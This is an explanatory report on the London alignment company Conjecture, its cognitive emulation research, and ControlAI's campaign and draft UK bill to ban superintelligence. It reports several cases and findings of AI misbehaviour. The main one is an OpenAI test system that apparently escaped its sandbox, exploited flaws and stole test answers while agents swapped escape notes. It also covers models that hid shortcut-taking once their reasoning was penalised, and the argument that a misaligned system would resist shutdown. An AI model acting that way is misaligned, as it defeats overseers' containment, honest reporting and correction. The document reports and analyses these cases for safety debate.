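# Conjecture and ControlAI: a London alignment company and the campaign to ban superintelligence

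## What are Conjecture and ControlAI, and how are they connected?

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, a London company, in 2022 to research how to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. ControlAI is a non-profit campaign group, also in London, that wants governments to ban the development of AI far more capable than people. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, previously led strategy and governance at Conjecture. Leahy advised ControlAI while he was still head of Conjecture. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was closing, and he became ControlAI's US Director.

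### Alignment, AGI and superintelligence

Both organisations come out of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their makers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train modern AI models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts the very large set of numbers that makes up a neural network until its outputs score well on some measure, but developers cannot easily tell from those numbers what the network has learned. Good training scores also do not show how the system will act in situations that the training did not cover.

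Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI far more capable than people in all areas. ControlAI's campaign home page, *Superintelligent AI*, defines it as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation.

The fear of extinction comes from combining these ideas. A system that outperformed people at science, business and persuasion could acquire resources and influence that people now hold. If its goals differed from theirs, even through an accident of training, it would have reason to resist correction or shutdown, because either would keep it from reaching those goals. People would then be competing with a system more capable than they are. ControlAI adds that superintelligence could arrive before 2030 and that no method exists to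 contain or control it. Much of the argument's urgency depends on these two claims. A reader who thinks such systems are decades away, or who expects alignment research to keep pace with them, can accept the rest of the reasoning and still see no emergency.

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and public figures, including Leahy, signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed it, and their companies continued to build AI. Leahy and these companies therefore disagree more about how to respond to the danger than about whether it exists.

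### From EleutherAI to Conjecture

Leahy came to this position after several years of building language models and giving them away. In 2019, while OpenAI was withholding the full version of GPT-2, Leahy, then a student, trained a similar model from a dormitory room but delayed releasing it out of concern for safety. In July 2020, Leahy, Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI, a volunteer group that met on Discord and set out to make an open copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2. The group published a training dataset called The Pile that December, the GPT-Neo models in March 2021, and GPT-J-6B, then the largest open model of the GPT-3 type, in June 2021. It released GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters, in February 2022.

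EleutherAI's founders defended this on safety grounds, arguing that some alignment research is only possible on a large trained model, which few people outside the big laboratories had in 2020. Critics have since replied that open releases also helped new competitors enter the race. They point to Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, which recruited much of its first team from EleutherAI's server. Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, said in 2023 that EleutherAI had more or less split in two, with one part working on capabilities at Stability and the other on alignment at Conjecture.

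The third founder, Alfour, had run Marigold, a firm of more than 30 people that developed core software for the cryptocurrency network Tezos. According to Plural, a venture capital firm that invested in Conjecture, Leahy became chief executive, Alfour chief operating officer and Black chief technology officer.

Accounts differ on when Conjecture began. Some put it in late 2021, with a team of four, but Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) dates its formation to March 2022, with three founders and five early employees. The company announced itself publicly on 8 April 2022 and marked its second anniversary in February 2024, which fits an early 2022 start. March 2022 is the better date, though the founders may well have been working together some months before.

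### Investors, products and the question of control

Most alignment groups at the time relied on grants. Conjecture (2022) announced itself as a for-profit company with products on the market. It expected investment to let it grow quickly. If it appealed to many investors, it could choose those who supported its mission and then offer researchers several years of security to develop their ideas. The founders kept complete control of the company, which protected the research from investors who might later want faster returns. But it also meant that no outside board could overrule the founders if they let products displace the research, and critics urged them to fix this.

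The announcement named seven backers:

- Nat Friedman, former chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub
- Daniel Gross, co-founder of a startup accelerator
- Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe
- Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of Tezos
- Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI
- Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX

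Plural also lists Conjecture among its investments and names Ian Hogarth as the partner responsible.

It is less clear how much they invested. Published figures include $10 million and $25 million, and Conjecture gave no total in its launch announcement or its review that November. The $10 million figure is firmer, because Conjecture had the chance to correct it before its critics published it in 2023. It covers only 2022, and most of the money came from commercial investors. Later investment could account for the $25 million figure.

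Conjecture reported that by November 2022, the month FTX collapsed, its senior staff had spent much more time than they expected seeking money from the established funders of alignment research. It said it had also shaped its research for a few months so that those funders could follow it easily, which slowed the work. The staff concluded that they should have built products earlier and looked more to venture capital. They were setting up a separately branded product arm, Lemma Labs, and planned to produce many demonstrations quickly and see which ones outside testers liked. They also repeated a promise not to build models beyond the state of the art in order to have something to sell.

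Conjecture released its first public product, a transcription tool called Verbalize, in early 2023. The company had at least 22 employees by then, and outside observers estimated that about a third of them worked on products. Verbalize was easy to use but apparently no more powerful than transcription models that anyone could download for free. This was a weakness in the business model, because Conjecture had promised to stay behind the frontier and so had to compete on something other than the strength of its models. Its later research, on AI that reasons in human-like, inspectable steps, was partly an attempt to find another advantage.

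### How ControlAI began, and who runs it

Conjecture's founders built the company to do technical research, not to lobby, and were "initially dismissive that coordination was tractable", according to its November 2022 review. Coordination here means getting laboratories and researchers to agree on what to build and how fast. Eight months of dealing with other researchers changed the founders' minds. Other alignment laboratories were more willing to cooperate than they had assumed. Alignment researchers argued in good faith and could be persuaded, which made the staff hopeful that open debate could change what people worked on. Many people experienced in machine learning had never heard a strong technical case for alignment, so long conversations might win some of them over. That December, Alfour debated the main points of disagreement on Slack with Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment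 Research Center. The debate was one of a series of such exchanges with people at other organisations.

ControlAI took the same effort to governments. It was active by October 2023, when Leahy worked with it to press for a halt to AGI development before the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted that November.

Sources disagree on whether Leahy co-founded ControlAI. Longterm Wiki's *Personnel*, an online database entry, lists Leahy as a co-founder from November 2023, but it relies on a single source, which an AI model checked, and the start date falls after the October campaigning. ControlAI's *About Us* gives the title "Founder & CEO" to Miotti alone, and Leahy's role before 2026 is usually described as adviser. Leahy was clearly close to the campaign from its first months, but ControlAI's own account deserves more weight than the database, so Miotti is best described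 as the founder and Leahy as an adviser.

The two staffs overlapped in other ways. Adam Shimi, who managed Conjecture's programme for independent researchers, became a policy researcher at ControlAI. In 2024 Leahy, Alfour, Miotti, Shimi and Chris Scammell published *The Compendium*, which argues at length that the race to AGI is heading for catastrophe. Mathias Bonde leads ControlAI's advocacy and Sophie Toura leads its operations. ControlAI also has separate policy advisers for the UK and the US.

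In the UK, ControlAI is a private company limited by guarantee, a common form for non-profits. It has no shareholders, and its members promise a small sum towards its debts if it closes. In the US it is a 501(c)(4), which may make lobbying its main activity, while an ordinary American charity may lobby only within limits. This suits a group that drafts bills and briefs legislators. A 501(c)(4) also need not disclose its donors to the public, and ControlAI names no funders on its *About Us* page. The omission is notable because ControlAI asks lawmakers to close off a whole line of industrial development, and readers cannot check whether any donor stands to gain. Conjecture, a private company, named its backers on the day it launched.

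### Why Leahy wants the race stopped

Leahy's public argument covers both the methods companies use to make AI behave and what happens if those methods fail in a system much more capable than people.

Leahy criticises reinforcement learning from human feedback more than any other method. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that would score well. This training is a large part of why chatbots are polite. In February 2023, after Microsoft's new Bing chatbot had threatened some of its users, Leahy told *Time* magazine that such training puts "a nice little mask" with a smiley face on a system that remains alien underneath. On this view, the model stays polite in ordinary use, but an unexpected prompt can expose the behaviour that the training had hidden.

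The Bing episode showed that the training had not reached every situation. Leahy makes the stronger claim that the gap between how a model behaves and what is going on inside it does not close as models become more powerful. A defender of the method could answer that more feedback from a wider range of situations will keep narrowing the gap. But people can rate only the answers they see, and the cases that matter most for extinction are those in which a system is too capable for its raters to judge or has some reason to behave well only while they are watching. Someone who could look inside the network and read its goals could settle the matter. One of the first things Conjecture worked on was interpretability, the research that attempts this.

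The second part of the argument has hardened over time. In March 2023 Leahy signed an open letter that asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Around that autumn's summit, Leahy was saying that if people build systems better than themselves at politics, science and manipulation, and do not control them, the future will belong to the systems. By August 2026 Leahy was calling for superintelligence to be illegal everywhere, in an interview summarised by Ashby (2026) in *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*. Leahy compared superintelligence with nuclear weapons there, but said it differs from them because it is "not a weapon or tool - it's an adversary".

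That difference turns an argument for caution into one for prohibition. If superintelligence were a weapon, each country would have a reason to get it first, and a country that held back would give its rivals the advantage. If it is an adversary, whoever builds it is destroyed along with everyone else, so it doesn't matter who gets there first. A ban would then serve each government's own interest, and none would need to rely on the others' goodwill. This argument depends on the premise that nobody will be able to control superintelligence. A government that thinks its own laboratories have even a fair chance of controlling it would again have a reason to build it first.

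Leahy's main example in the interview was a recent incident at OpenAI. By Leahy's account, as Ashby reports it, the company was testing an AI system inside a sandbox, a computer environment cut off from the internet. The system was struggling with a test when it found a previously unknown software flaw, broke out, and moved between machines until it reached one with an internet connection. From there it attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found a second unknown flaw, and stole the test's answers. Hugging Face at first suspected a foreign state. OpenAI later discovered that several AI agents had been using an internal message board to leave one another notes about exploits and ways to escape.

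An episode like this supports the first part of Leahy's case better than the second. The system pursued a small goal, getting the answers to a test, by means no one had approved, and the barriers around it failed. But nothing in the story suggests hostility to people. Leahy would reply that the same disregard for limits would be enough, even without hostility, in a system with far greater abilities and larger goals.

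### The end of Conjecture

In March 2026 Leahy published *Conjecture: A Retrospective* on a personal newsletter, announcing that the project was drawing to a close and that Leahy was joining ControlAI as US Director. The newest article on Conjecture's website dates from 2 December 2024, fifteen months earlier, and sets out a roadmap for "cognitive software", the company's term for programs that combine ordinary code with small, tested calls to language models. The announcement did not itself dissolve the company, and its website has stayed online.

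Leahy has continued to make the argument publicly in his new role. In September 2026, when the *New York Post* reported that AI companies had recorded tens of thousands of potential safety incidents, he said that models had been seen "doing things they were told not to do" and asked whether some of those were crimes.

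## What did Conjecture research, and what came of cognitive emulation?

In 2022 Conjecture's staff studied the insides of neural networks, wrote theory about language models, drew up rules for keeping dangerous findings secret and ran a programme for independent researchers. In February 2023 the company turned to a single proposal, cognitive emulation, which meant building AI that reasons in human-like, inspectable steps and whose abilities have known limits. By the end of 2024 this had become the last stage of a plan for better software tools. Neither the proposal nor the plan included measurements of whether the idea worked.

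### Looking inside neural networks

A neuron is a unit in a network that takes in many numbers and puts out one. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity, so listing what each neuron does explains little about the network.

In September 2022 Conjecture's interpretability team suggested a different unit, the polytope. In a common type of network, a neuron is off and outputs zero if its total input is negative. Otherwise it is on and passes the total along unchanged. Once you know which neurons are on, the rest is multiplication and addition, so the whole network reduces to one formula, f(x) = Wx + b. Inputs that switch on the same neurons share the same W and b, and together fill a flat-sided region, or polytope. The network divides its possible inputs into many such regions, each with its own formula. The team found less polysemanticity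 in polytopes than in neurons. But in its review that November, Conjecture called the work's practical usefulness "negligible", because nobody could yet use polytopes to do anything they could not do before.

The team's work on sparse autoencoders had more influence. Anthropic's researchers had suggested that a network stores more concepts, or "features", than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It turns a list of neuron outputs, x, into a longer list, h, and then rebuilds the original from h. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

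‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises differences between x̂ and x. The second penalises the total size of the entries in h, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The autoencoder therefore represents each x with only a few nonzero entries, and ideally each entry stands for one feature.

Conjecture's list of publications, *Latest Articles*, dates the interim report to 13 December 2022. The team made artificial data from features it had chosen, and a very simple autoencoder recovered those features. This was encouraging, but a real language model has no known list of correct features to compare against.

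Other groups applied the method to real models. Lee Sharkey, the interim report's lead author, had left Conjecture by September 2023, when he and several colleagues used it on small language models. Anthropic published similar work the following month, and in May 2024 it extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a simpler method was better at spotting harmful intent in users' prompts, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. By then sparse autoencoders were a standard research tool, but researchers could not rely on them to read a network's goals.

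### Simulators, secrecy and Refine

Conjecture's most popular theoretical work was *Simulators*, which two staff members published under the shared pseudonym janus. A model trained to predict text can continue a doctor's notes or a villain's speech equally well, so janus proposed treating the model as a simulator and the doctor and the villain as "simulacra", characters that it produces. On this view, asking what the model wants may be a mistake, because the apparent wants belong to whichever character the prompt called up.

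Some readers thought this the most important conceptual advance of the year. But Conjecture reported that experienced researchers had not found the idea helpful, and that the company had spent months on one main output. A related post in November 2022 argued that training on human feedback had caused an OpenAI model to keep giving the same few answers. The author later added a correction because several sources had said that OpenAI did not train the model that way.

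The company also worried that its discoveries might help others build more powerful AI. In July 2022 it published a policy on "infohazards", meaning information that is dangerous to spread, and made it binding on all staff. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* requires every secret or private project to have a document listing who knows about it. One coordinator, Leahy, had access to everything. The company sought comments from outside researchers, and *Conjecture internal infohazard policy* names Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky among them. It hoped that other laboratories would follow, but by November none had publicly committed to a similar policy.

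*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), an anonymous article about the company, pointed out that if only the chief executive can see all the research, colleagues cannot easily tell him that the research as a whole is going wrong. It added that Leahy, or a majority of the owners, could overturn the secrecy policy. The secrecy later made it hard for outsiders to judge cognitive emulation.

Adam Shimi ran Refine, Conjecture's incubator for independent alignment researchers. Conjecture thought the field had too few ideas and that mentors steered newcomers towards existing ones. Five people took part in 2022, each developing their own research agenda. Most said the main benefit was a better understanding of the field and its hard problems. The programme did not produce the radically different agendas it was set up to find, and Conjecture decided not to run it again.

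Conjecture wrote in its November review that "most of our efforts to date have not made meaningful progress". It moved its researchers to shorter projects and, with limited money, decided to concentrate on one agenda.

### Why cognitive emulation aimed at limits

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation: A Naive AI Safety Proposal* (2023) begins by criticizing how developers improve AI. They train larger models with more computing power, and the models gain abilities that nobody designed. Formulas called power laws predict how a model's average error will fall as the model grows, but not which abilities it will gain. People were still finding new uses for GPT-3, and new ways for it to fail, long after its release. Developers who work this way cannot tell when a harmless system is about to become dangerous.

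Conjecture therefore set aside the problem of giving an AGI the right goals and chose one it considered much simpler: boundedness, which means being able to say in advance what a system cannot do. It wanted the limits to be roughly human. Society has long experience of managing people whose motives it cannot see. A bank does not need to know whether each cashier is honest, because it knows roughly how much damage one cashier can do and designs its controls to match. Laws rest on similar assumptions about what people can do. Conjecture argued that these laws would fail for AGI because nobody can guarantee that an AGI will stay within those assumptions.

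By "emulation" Conjecture meant reproducing the steps of human thought in a form that people could inspect, whether those steps ran on ordinary code or on neural networks. For example, a chess program should play well for the same reasons that a good human player does. The company did not mean copying a brain, which some futurists have imagined doing by scanning a person's brain and running it on a computer. You might trust such a copy because you trusted the person and the scanning, but you still wouldn't know how it worked.

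The proposal uses the word "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone knowing why. Conjecture accepted that it would need some Magic, but wanted to use as little as possible and keep track of where it was. It compared this to the programming language Rust, which normally prevents certain memory errors and makes programmers mark any section of code where that protection is off.

Conjecture also had a test of success: you should be able to replace the people in any arrangement with cognitive emulations without much change in how it behaves. Conjecture expected that such systems could be directed to many different tasks, as people can, and that its engineers could mostly leave out human emotions and desires. It gave no evidence for this large assumption. People's ability to pursue a task may depend on their motives more than Conjecture assumed.

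Cognitive emulation resembles process supervision, in which trainers reward a model for each good step of its reasoning. A model rewarded only for its final answer may reach it by a method its trainers would reject. Both ideas are meant to make a system reach its answers by a sound method. But process supervision is a way of training a model, whereas Conjecture wanted to build the whole system out of understandable parts, so that it would have no hidden way of reaching an answer. Conjecture credited similar ideas to Christiano, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and the research organisation Ought, among others.

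Conjecture acknowledged several gaps in its proposal. A malicious or careless user could still do great harm with a cognitive emulation. The system would not be safe to leave unsupervised, and nobody should expect human-like thinking to stay safe after endless self-improvement. The proposal also offered no method for aligning superintelligence. Conjecture planned to use bounded systems to speed up alignment research before anyone deployed an AGI.

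The proposal also didn't explain how to build a cognitive emulation system. Conjecture said it was withholding technical details because other companies were racing towards powerful AI. Orpheus16 and NicholasKees (2023) asked for more detail that March in *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*. Leahy replied that a post answering the community's questions would follow within a couple of weeks. A later commenter asked whether the post was still coming.

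### The 2024 roadmap

Leahy and Alfour (2024) gave the fullest public account in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, published that December. They now presented AI safety largely as a problem of software engineering. Cognitive software, in their sense, does the sort of job you could describe on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern. Programmers can test each part of an ordinary program separately, but they can't do this with the inside of a neural network. Developers instead test the whole model on a set of tasks, and fixing a failure on one may cause another elsewhere.

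Their roadmap had five phases:

- **Infrastructure.** Conjecture's researchers kept losing time to databases, logins and servers. The company built Tactics, an online platform that handled these, so that a developer could put a small AI program online with a single line of code. The public could already use it.
- **A programming language.** CTAC, short for "Cognitive TACtics", mixed ordinary programming with instructions to a language model. Its designers borrowed from Ltac, a language for writing computer-checked proofs, in which one command can try a step and undo everything if it fails. CTAC was also available, but Leahy and Alfour called it an early proof of concept.
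- **More tasks.** The model for this phase was Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 learned to play Minecraft by writing short programs and reusing them. People can read such programs before they run, watch them running and study the record afterwards. Voyager also showed how this goes wrong, since its library filled up with near-duplicates such as "mineFiveCoalOresV2.js". Conjecture had built some debugging tools for its own use but had not released them.
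- **Harder tasks.** Here Conjecture wanted to teach a model one piece of knowledge at a time, check what else the lesson had changed, and undo it if necessary. Ideally it would start from an "Empty Language Model" that had learned patterns but no facts. That cost too much to train, so the company was working on adjusting existing models. It reported significant progress but published no results with the roadmap.
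- **Cognitive emulation.** Programs would finally reproduce human ways of thinking, such as the tricks that mathematicians pass on to one another by word of mouth. Leahy and Alfour left the details for "another day".

Conjecture had built a hosting platform and an early programming language. Both might have been useful to developers, but neither tested the central claim of 2023. The roadmap included no error rates, no comparison with ordinary models, and no case in which the company predicted what a system could not do and then tried to prove itself wrong. Even a small experiment of that kind would have provided more evidence about boundedness than the platform did.

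### What checking each step can achieve

A hypothetical example, devised for this report and not taken from Conjecture, shows the practical appeal of small, tested steps. Suppose a program processes an insurance claim in ten steps, and each step is right 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If checks catch and repair 90% of the errors, the error rate for each step falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance of a faultless claim rises to 0.998¹⁰, or about 98%. The benefit grows with the length of the job. In a 100-step job, the chance of a faultless result is about 13% without checks and 82% with them.

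That is a large gain in reliability, but it does not make the program safe. A step counts as right if it does what its designer asked, so a program for filing fraudulent claims could score just as well. The calculation also counts all mistakes equally, but safety depends heavily on how bad the worst one could be.

The result also depends on the assumption of independence. If the same language model does the work and the checking, it may miss its own mistakes. If the checks catch only half of the errors, the chance of a faultless claim falls to about 90%. If a model were trying to deceive its users, its errors would turn up where the checks were weakest rather than at random.

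### Opaque parts, faster rivals and hidden reasoning

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* summary page recommends training language models for specific, predictable tasks and using them sparingly. This can limit what a system can do even if nobody understands the models inside it. For example, a model that may only answer "approve" or "refer to a human" cannot do much else. The limit weakens as the model gets more freedom. If it can write code that the system runs, its designers have to work out what that code might do, which they were trying to avoid. Several limited parts may also do things together that none of them can do alone.

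Human-like thinking may not be very transparent. A club-level chess player commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Cognitive Emulation* objected that people find good moves mostly by intuition they cannot explain, plus a little looking ahead. The commenter thought AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, played in much the same way. If so, a faithful emulation of a chess player would contain a good deal of Magic, and removing it would make the emulation less human-like. Conjecture had conceded that much human intuition is Magic in its sense, but did not explain how to replace it.

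Other readers asked what "human-level" would mean for software, since a program can run much faster than a person and make thousands of copies of itself. One copy at human speed is little more useful than a new employee, but a thousand fast copies may far exceed the limits that laws and institutions are built around. A cognitive emulation would therefore need limits on its speed and numbers, as well as on its reasoning, to be useful for alignment research without becoming dangerous.

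Competition was another difficulty. Conjecture admitted that its route to AGI was slower, and compared AlphaZero with Deep Blue, the older chess computer that needed a lot of design by hand and was much weaker. One reader, who broadly liked the idea, guessed that the approach would take 10 to 15 years, while ordinary AI might become catastrophic within about five. *A response to Conjecture’s CoEm proposal* warned that if the new design did work, rivals would copy its abilities and might leave out the precautions.

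Cognitive emulation started as a way to get through the AI race safely, but it could only work if governments slowed the race first. One commenter asked whether Conjecture expected lawmakers to ban AI that lacked its safeguards. By 2024 Leahy and Alfour were saying explicitly that their roadmap assumed the world would choose not to go straight for superintelligence.

A model's readable reasoning may not show what the model is really doing. Google (October 2026) reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that, during training, it had accidentally applied a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model then openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Judging the model by its written reasoning would therefore have overstated its improvement. Google cites the accident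 as a reason not to penalise written reasoning. Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025) had found the same problem at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. When they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it kept cheating and hid its intent. They too advised against strong training pressure on written reasoning.

A defender of cognitive emulation could reply that these models were free to write one thing and do another. In a well-designed cognitive program, each step receives only what the previous step wrote down, so it has to rely on the visible record. This advantage is perhaps the best argument for the approach, but it covers only what passes between steps. Within a step, a language model can still reach its answer for reasons it does not write down, and training it to produce records that please reviewers could teach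 it to hide those reasons. Conjecture's own researchers had warned in July 2022 that an unaligned AI would have a reason to make its thoughts hard to read.

### The anonymous critique of 2023

*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* appeared in June 2023. Its authors included a technical safety researcher and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community, which funds much alignment work. They thought Conjecture's research, taken together, would at best meet the standard for a workshop paper, which is lower than that for a full conference paper. They said the research often failed to separate evidence from speculation. They also thought the company had grown too fast, before it had a promising result, and urged it to stop hiring junior people.

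They also criticised Conjecture's conduct. They had heard that Leahy stressed products to investors and safety to everyone else, and that Conjecture exaggerated its standing when it spoke to government. They said its staff met criticism with many weak counter-arguments or by hinting at the critic's motives. The first version advised people not to work there. A later version softened this to a preference for most other safety organisations.

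These charges are hard to assess because the sources for the most serious ones were confidential. One charge that readers could check was about the copy of GPT-2 that Leahy made as a student. Leahy had reported that it had a perplexity of 43.79 on a standard test, where a lower score means the model predicts text better. OpenAI's full model scored 18.34 and its smallest version 29.41, so the copy was much weaker than Leahy had first claimed. Leahy had already publicly admitted the mistakes.

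Several commenters thought the article unfair. One argued that a laboratory looking for rare breakthroughs should expect most projects to fail, and that Conjecture had clearly labelled its short reports as preliminary. This commenter knew independent researchers who had changed direction because of Conjecture's work on sparse autoencoders, and said staff had told them that investors understood the safety mission. Another replied that funders have to judge an organisation by something, and that output is a reasonable place to start. A former colleague of Leahy's from EleutherAI was also disappointed by the research but was not persuaded by the attack on his character.

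Later events partly support those who defended Conjecture's research. Sparse autoencoders became important within months of the critique, so at least one of the company's quick, unfinished reports was worth publishing. But Conjecture gained little from it. Many of its interpretability researchers, including Sharkey, had left after the move to cognitive emulation, and others developed the method.

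Conjecture called the article a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. It agreed that its research output had been weak, but said that the critics had relied on old, private discussions with funders. The critics replied that more than 90% of their material came from public information and their own impressions. Conjecture also saw a disagreement about strategy behind the personal criticism. The critics were willing to recommend safety jobs at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, while Conjecture regarded those companies as the main source of the danger. It wrote that anyone who wanted to slow the race should "push for a ban on developing superintelligence" and oppose the companies trying to build it.

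## What does ControlAI ask governments to do?

ControlAI asks governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, first in their own countries and then by treaty. ControlAI took about three years to settle on that demand. In 2023 it campaigned for a cap on computing power and then for a ban on deepfakes, and the statement it asks British parliamentarians to sign still doesn't mention a ban. It set out the details of the prohibition in a bill it drafted and published in September 2026.

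### The summit and the deepfake campaign

Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, AI companies were offering voluntary policies for handling dangerous models. ControlAI campaigned for binding limits instead. That autumn Miotti and the policy researcher Akash Wasil proposed a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train a single AI system. Developers would have to show that a potentially dangerous experiment was safe before they ran it. An international body, the Multinational AGI Consortium, would conduct the most advanced research, and its member countries would forbid such research everywhere else. The 28 countries at the summit and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they did not agree on any limits on development.

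ControlAI next campaigned on deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video that imitate a real person. It wanted a ban on making or spreading them without that person's consent. It also wanted everyone in the supply chain to be liable: the company that trained the model, the service that offered it, the business that supplied the computing power, and the user. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, and the youth group Encode Justice backed the campaign. In February 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of others signed an open letter with similar demands.

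British law has since moved part of the way toward what ControlAI proposed. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share an intimate deepfake without consent, but not to make one. In Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), an MP was still calling deepfake pornography a "glaring omission" from the Act. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to make such an image or ask someone else to make it, and the offence took effect in early 2026. Ministers also used the Crime and Policing Bill to address tools built to produce child abuse images or fake nudes. These measures mostly target users and purpose-built tools, so the developer of a general image model carries much less liability than ControlAI proposed.

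### A 20-year plan and a milder statement

In October 2024 Miotti and three co-authors published *A Narrow Path*, a plan in three phases. In the first, "Safety", governments would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would license large training runs and forbid AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of its computing environment, and AI whose abilities its developers could not bound in advance. The last ban would make boundedness, which Conjecture had treated as a design goal, a legal requirement.

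The second phase, "Stability", would add a treaty, an international commission to set limits on computing power, and a joint laboratory, so that no country felt it had to race. In the third, "Flourishing", scientists would develop a proper theory of intelligence and use it to build powerful AI that people could control.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, the text for UK parliamentarians, is much milder. It notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It distinguishes specialised AI, which it says boosts growth, innovation and public services, from superintelligence, which "would compromise national and global security". It urges the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

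A parliamentarian who supports safety tests for large models would have no reason to refuse to sign all of this, and could still vote against a ban. The same web page invites members to champion a "surgical" AI bill, and ControlAI has offered them a full draft. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an article for Labour supporters on LabourList, called more directly for a law "making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal".

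### How the draft bill defines superintelligence

Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped write the bill, according to ControlAI's summary page, *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would give its main powers to the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing and domestic security.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It defines an AI system as a system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify.

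The bill's definition differs from the usual one, which Miotti had used in *The AI Ban We Need* (2025). A hacking program that was useless at everything else could meet the bill's definition if it could disable the police. The definition doesn't require the system to act on its own, so it might also cover a weapon that a hostile government controlled completely.

Under the draft, anyone who intentionally works to develop such a system, or to help others develop one, commits an offence, as does anyone who recklessly disregards the risk of doing so. Deploying or operating one is also an offence. People who develop one deliberately cannot cite intended benefits, compliance with a voluntary safety code, or some other research purpose as a defence. The prohibition binds the Crown, so the government could not build superintelligence either.

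### Precursors, powers and penalties

A law against finished superintelligence would come into play very late, so much of the draft deals with "precursors".

Under the draft, the Home Secretary would monitor computing power as a precursor resource. Large suppliers would have to record who used their AI computing capacity, how much they used and, as far as the supplier knew, for what purpose. Every supplier would have to report suspected offences. The draft sets no numerical limit on computing power, unlike ControlAI's 2023 proposal.

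The draft lists four precursor skills:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- obtaining enough money to buy infrastructure, services or staff
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or robots that can injure people

A skill counts only if the AI can use it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding behaviour that builds these skills, and manage other abilities likely to carry over into them. Before imposing such rules, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament how each precaution is expected to reduce the risk. The Home Secretary would then have to review that explanation at least every six months.

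The draft classes AI that automates AI research as a precursor "accelerant" and bans it outright. The ban applies when the AI influences the direction of the research and no person has approved that direction before each important stage. An engineer could still use a language model to write code for an experiment the engineer had designed, but a company that let AI agents choose and run their own experiments would be breaking the law.

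Inspectors could enter business premises, demand access to an AI system and test it while forbidding the company to watch. The Home Secretary could suspend work that appeared to break the rules and might contribute to superintelligence. An emergency direction could stop a company that had broken no rule if one of the four skills was approaching a level that threatened national security. The direction would last up to six months, and the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament reasons for renewing it.

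The maximum penalty for developing superintelligence, or for working on a banned accelerant, is life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each further day the offence continues. A court would confiscate the models, data, code and hardware involved and normally order their destruction. The American bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the same month is harsher on companies. His Senate office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* lists a "corporate death penalty".

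The draft attaches the fine for ignoring the precautions to the wrong provision. It cites subsection 13(7), which requires the Home Secretary to review the assessment, but the offence is in 13(9). Parliament could easily correct the error.

The Home Secretary would also be legally required to seek a worldwide ban, with inspections and ways of pressing other countries to join. The requirement is only to "seek to secure" a treaty, so a government that tried and failed would have complied. Ministers would convene at least one international meeting every six months. The government would prepare for superintelligence appearing anywhere in the world and rehearse its plans twice a year.

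MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported the draft's publication on 7 September. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reported that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill the next day under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives an MP a short speech to argue for a new law. The full text often follows later. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, describes the introduced bill as having the same definition, controls on precursors, criminal offences and treaty duty as the draft.

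### A hypothetical hacking agent

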